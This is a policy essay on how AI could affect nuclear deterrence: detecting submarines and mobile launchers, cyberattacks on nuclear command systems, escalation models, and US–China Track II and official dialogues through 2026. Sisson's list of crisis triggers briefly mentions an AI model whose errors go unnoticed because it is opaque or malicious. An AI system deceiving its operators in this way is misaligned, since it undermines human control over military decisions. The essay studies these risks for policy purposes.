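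Mobile missiles are easier to find. Winter-Levy sees finding them as the kind of pattern-recognition problem that AI already handles well. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile missiles, the attacker bombards the area around each launcher with nuclear warheads, so narrowing the search area also reduces the number of warheads needed. But Horowitz notes that an attacker would still have to track every launcher at once, pass on the locations, and strike before the launchers moved. The defender could respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, or driving faster. If AI does weaken retaliatory forces, it will probably weaken land-based ones first, which would worry Moscow and Beijing more than Washington.

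An attacker also could never rehearse a whole disarming strike, and it would have almost no room for error, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 60 submarines and launchers, independently of the rest. It would still miss at least one about 45% of the time.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* objects that disarming strikes have been too costly rather than physically impossible, so a state far ahead in AI might manage one. This is more plausible against forces on land than against submarines, but a sudden lead would undermine Stefanick's forecast, which assumes that rivals' sensors improve at roughly the same pace. Winter-Levy accepts that forces could be temporarily vulnerable. Soviet submarines were from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the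 US Navy was good at tracking them, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Submarines in port, by contrast, are visible to satellites. Jones worries about drone attacks on bases and cites drones that approached the French missile submarines' piers in December 2025.

Sisson also worries about cyberattacks on NC3, which AI could make more sophisticated. If a state believed that it had disabled an adversary's command systems, she writes, "nuclear deterrence would dissolve." Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain part of the problem. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. At the February forum, Talmadge said that cyberattacks had not greatly changed the war in Ukraine, but that they still mattered for deterrence because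 they could affect nuclear command.

### From conventional war to nuclear crisis

Stefanick warns that conventional naval operations in or near the bastions could endanger missile submarines. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent through steps whose effect neither side intended.

Talmadge doubts that new technology often causes escalation by itself. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examined three Cold War cases and found little evidence that technology was the main driver of otherwise avoidable escalation. She suggests that it is more often an intervening variable, linking a deeper cause to escalation. In a talk on the same research, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, she reported a preliminary finding that where technology and escalation were connected, policymakers had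 usually intended the escalation. The US Maritime Strategy of 1986, which Stefanick describes, seems to fit this finding. Quiet submarines made it possible to hunt Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, but the Navy chose that strategy and announced it. However, Talmadge studied only three cases, and none involved machine learning, which can mislead its own users in ways that a quiet submarine cannot.

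Sisson makes room for both accident and intention in the joint paper. She defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states with four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with one of three technical failures:

- an error in the AI model that people can identify;
- an error they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or malicious;
- a natural distortion of the signal, such as the sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm.

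Escalation can also start with the way a government uses AI. Sisson lists four such uses. A government can disrupt a system's function or destroy the system, either intentionally or through an accident or unauthorized act. Disruption includes corrupting data or flooding a system with it, while destruction can be physical or by cyberattack. If Talmadge is right, deliberate uses deserve more attention than malfunctions.

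In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. One side has an idle launcher whose missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The other side's AI model wrongly identifies the launcher as about to fire on that side's ships. This false detection is the initiation. Officers with a long list of targets to approve order an air strike, which is the action. The effect is that the strike kills the launcher's crew and destroys a missile that could have carried a nuclear warhead.

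The other government must choose its response without knowing that there was an error. It may well conclude that a campaign against its nuclear forces has begun, so it disperses its remaining launchers and jams the attacker's satellites. The jamming is an intentional disruption in Sisson's terms, and it starts a second cycle, because the attacker's warning officers lose part of their view just as the launchers begin to move. Both governments are now in the kind of crisis where an alarm from a single sensor can look 91% certain, even though no AI has made a nuclear decision.

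The two governments would also classify this crisis differently, because the attacker suffered a technical failure but its enemy saw an intentional act of destruction. This can happen in Sisson's model because states observe only each other's actions, not the causes. Separating nuclear and conventional missiles would reduce the confusion, but Sun thinks telling them apart is often technically infeasible.

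### Ranking risks without probabilities

Governments cannot guard against every such sequence, so Sisson proposes three ways to decide which to address first. They could rank dangers by risk, the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis. Or they could ask how soon each capability will be ready for military use. She sees faults in all three methods and no basis for trusting one more than another.

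Sun objects to the first method because "probability remains incalculable" without enough data on real failures of military AI. Sisson had already conceded that there was no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities. This matters because nobody can measure the chance of an attack, yet raising the assumed chance from one in a million to one in 1,000 in the early-warning example moved the answer from 1% to 91%. Sun also notes that no list of scenarios can be complete, and that ranking by readiness could miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. He would deal with the most mature systems first while watching for surprises. He also thinks the model needs more technical detail and more attention to politics, since crises can come from misperception and malice as well as malfunctions.

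In her reply, Sisson agrees that the model leaves out much of the technical detail and political context. She says she meant it to be useful, not to prove or predict anything, because discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on. She does not return to the missing probabilities, though she argued earlier in the paper that uncertainty does not justify inaction.

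Her other two methods don't need them. In a ranking by readiness, AI that helps select conventional targets would come near the top because American forces have already used it in Iran. AI that can find submarines would come near the bottom, but Sun fears that such a ranking would miss immature technologies like this.

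## Evidence from the US–China dialogue, and the proposals that followed

Sisson and Sun's exchange about ranking risks came out of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials take part without representing their governments. These talks are the only evidence in this debate of what informed Americans and Chinese will agree to when they discuss the subject face to face.

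### How the dialogue worked

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, traced the dialogue to a session on AI governance at a forum in July 2019. Brookings then proposed bilateral talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the first round followed in October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, recalled that people were talking a lot about an AI arms race, but the two countries had very little contact. He and his colleagues believed that nuclear nonproliferation norms had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and then spread, and they hoped AI norms would do the same. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's CISS.

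For the first few years the participants published nothing. Meserole thought privacy eased the pressure on them, and that much of the progress came from dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged written memos. He thought the most useful were those on how AI fails. If each country thinks the other doesn't understand these failures, it will expect its rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and it will be tempted to neglect safety to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts do understand them weakens the argument for doing so, although it cannot show that the rival's armed forces listen to those experts.

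The teams also found that they meant different things by the same words, so they produced two parallel glossaries, one by each side's experts, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared official definitions of six terms, including autonomy, lethality and human-machine interaction. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control," it wanted to learn why the two sides understood the phrase differently.

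Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. The first were simple hypotheticals that already included AI and nuclear use, which the participants were willing to discuss. Later, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned something about what each side feared from how their choices differed. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop.

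Leaving out the country's name made it easier to talk, but it also removed the main difficulty of a real crisis. In the hypothetical missile launcher case, the danger came from one government's belief that the other had attacked its nuclear forces on purpose. Players who don't know which country made the error don't have to overcome that suspicion.

Schneider made her most useful point about nuclear decisions while discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking across most tasks. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said Chinese experts disagreed. Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believed, because their beliefs would determine how far they trusted AI with large strategic decisions. She offered no data, but her argument is a fair reply to Singer's confidence that leaders will never hand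 the nuclear decision to AI. Leaders may be unwilling now because they doubt the machines, and they could change their minds. Her argument also implies that two governments with equally good systems might delegate very differently, and that each would have to guess how much the other trusted its own.

### Whether the dialogue led to the Lima statement

Kahl, who led the American team, told the webinar that the dialogue had revealed agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He added that the participants were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle, but he did not quite say that the dialogue had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary." In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University, who like Kahl and Forrest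 is not a disinterested observer, credits Track II talks in general with "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

The order of events fits their claim. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to open official talks on AI. In Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, Ryan Hass and Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, then urged the two governments to seek "tangible early wins." One example they gave was an understanding that the choice to launch nuclear weapons belongs to people alone. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the Track II teams had already reached such an understanding, covering "the final decision to use nuclear weapons." They wrote that one reason the teams had worked discreetly was to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The Lima statement followed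 seven months later and, like the experts' version, mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

But the United States had committed itself to human control in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon, so on the American side, at least, the idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue. Sullivan wrote that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations must have begun before Webster and Hass published their advice. The similar wording may only mean that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was the least anyone could agree on. Forrest's version is the weakest, because the glossaries came out just three months before Lima and the leaders did not define "human control".

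It is unclear why Beijing agreed. The dialogue could have played a part, since the Tsinghua center does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry. Showing that it did would require knowing when the experts reached their understanding, which Hass and Kahl do not say. It would also require a Chinese document or official confirming that the experts' work reached the negotiators before Beijing changed its position, and some reason to think Beijing would otherwise have refused. Such evidence may never appear. On the Brookings podcast from Geneva, Edelman said that one attraction of Track II is that governments have "total deniability." The record does support a smaller claim, that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle months before Xi affirmed it.

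The official AI talks probably contributed even less. The two governments met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Webster and Hass had noticed the mismatch in the accounts of the Woodside summit. The White House wrote of addressing the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency mentioned only setting up a dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Sun, however, counts it as progress in the Tsinghua collection that the governments formally discussed AI at all.

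### Kahl's proposals

In his reply to Sisson in their joint paper, Kahl suggests supplementing the Lima statement with a pledge by the United States and China not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. The Lima statement concerns how a government controls its own weapons, whereas this pledge would limit what it does to its rival's command systems. The pledge responds to Sisson's worry about cyberattacks on NC3. A government that could no longer see or reach its nuclear forces might conclude that a first strike had begun, so even an enemy at war with it has some reason not to interfere with those systems.

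Kahl gives the pledge one sentence and does not define interference. Malware that disables a launch network would surely count, as would a forged order. Espionage is harder to classify, because the victim may not be able to tell whether an intruder came to read messages or to block them later. The pledge also covers only interference that uses AI, so an ordinary cyberattack with the same effect would not break it, and the victim might never find out whether AI was used. A ban on interference by any means would be clearer, though probably harder to obtain.

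The rest of his list is more routine. Much of it is confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification that reduce the risk of misreading the other side. The two countries would agree on a list of the ways AI fails and on what counts as a deliberate or accidental disruption. They would exchange their principles for testing military AI and describe how they document it, without sharing code. In peacetime they would notify each other of exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms, and report the safety lessons afterwards. A person would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two governments would also agree on how to contact each other when an AI system did something unintended.

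In the launcher case, such a procedure would have let the attacker report its error quickly, in terms the other government already understood, though that government might still have thought the attacker was lying. Qi would use such a channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame. His template for a first message includes the time of the incident, the sector affected, any signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the incident.

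A channel also fails if nobody can be sure who is speaking. Kahl proposes that neither side use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and that both agree in advance on ways to authenticate text and voice. Dong also proposes an arrangement to give the two governments a few hours to consult before they respond politically to suspected AI-generated material. She points out that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy in 1962 took almost 12 hours to receive and decode, which helped persuade Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline the next year. A few hours may be enough to deal with a fake video, but a missile warning allows less than 30 minutes, so only authentication that both sides had already set up would help.

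### Verification and human control

Kahl expects agreements on the military use of AI to be difficult to verify because of what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem." Software with military uses, such as an offensive cyber tool, can sit on civilian networks as well as military ones. A military drone or satellite that runs AI may also look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but governments are less likely to allow that because it would expose the software's weaknesses and invite espionage.

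He responds by looking for "no-regrets" measures. Most of his proposals qualify, since a country that explains its testing principles or protects its hotline loses little if the other side does less. The NC3 pledge fits less well, because a government that kept it while its rival did not would give up a military option and get nothing in return, unless it already thought that option too dangerous to use.

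Sun argues that asserting human control is not enough, because its authenticity must be "demonstrable." This is a sensible demand that the Lima statement does not meet. He suggests keeping logs of errors and regular reports on systems that behave unexpectedly, but does not explain how a government could show these to a rival without revealing secrets. He also wants a human strictly "in" or "on" the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets for lethal force. Taken literally, "on" the loop would permit a launch that went ahead unless somebody stopped it, which American policy rules out. He may not have meant that, but the ambiguity is surprising given that he took part in a dialogue that spent years on terminology.

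Sun's point that nuclear and conventional missiles are often impossible to tell apart also applies to bombers and satellite links that serve both missions. He thinks trying to separate nuclear from conventional systems may even be counterproductive. Shared satellites complicate Kahl's pledge, because jamming one to win a conventional battle would also interfere with NC3. Sun would rather governments assess an adversary's intentions in real time, using combined data and some shared picture of the situation. But that would require rivals to exchange sensitive information during a crisis, which seems harder than keeping a pledge.

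In the Tsinghua collection he is more cautious. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks both countries should weigh the technology's possible benefits. He would divide nuclear operations into steps and look for acceptable red lines at each. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the human-control principle. Britain and France did so in 2022, so the remaining difficulty is Russia. On military matters he advises building on agreed principles rather than rushing into technical cooperation, so several of Kahl's measures might have to wait.

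### Restraint without a bargain

MacCarthy, of Brookings' Governance Studies program, and Carl Schonander, a technology policy consultant, think each president considered it wise to keep humans in control, whatever the other did. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce this, so the Lima statement wasn't a bargain. This helps reconcile Singer's view that the promise was easy with Sullivan's report that it took more than a year. It also suggests that Washington would have no reason to abandon the principle if it caught Beijing breaking it.

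They want the new official talks to work the same way. Technical experts would share their methods for testing and reducing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They oppose aiming for a treaty or "even shared norms," and would postpone discussing red lines until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They are arguing partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants agreements that constrain AI development in both countries. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo expects too much in hoping for a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation.

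This approach largely avoids the verification problem because the governments make no promises that need verifying. A narrow agenda also leaves less room for the drift that spoiled the Geneva meeting. But NC3 is not on their list, and parallel restraint works only where each government would hold back anyway. Kahl's exchange of testing principles would fit easily. His NC3 pledge would fit only if Washington and Beijing had each decided that attacking the other's nuclear command was a bad idea. If either still valued the option, it would want something in return for giving it up, along with proof that the other side had done the same.

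Their use of the Lima statement as a model is also a little odd, since a joint affirmation of human control looks very much like a shared norm. They could reply that norms may emerge from talks that were not meant to produce them.

### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, two years after the Geneva meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as keeping advanced models away from nonstate actors, which has little to do with nuclear command. In early September, Xiao observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda. She proposed starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also warned that an official who answers an emergency call may need outside help to understand it, because governments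 have the authority but much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange of their AI dialogue in November. According to the official Chinese list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Associated Press found that China's statement gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

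The incident channel is the closest the governments have come to adopting anything on Kahl's list. It also went somewhat further than MacCarthy and Schonander had expected, although they had suggested that the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. The Chinese list does not define an "AI incident," so a false alarm from an AI-assisted missile warning system could belong in either the new channel or the military one. Officials with a few minutes to act should not have to work out which to use. Kahl's proposed definitions would be useful here.

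Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports his remarks but quotes no written text of the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Brookings scheduled an online discussion of the official dialogue and the incident channel for November 23 (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026).

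If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it extends to conventional war. It might even cover the strikes on nuclear forces that worry O'Hanlon. But a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent described the AI as making the decision. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow AI to choose targets once a person had started the campaign. In the hypothetical launcher case, people started the war and officers approved the strike, so the attacker would have complied with the agreement.
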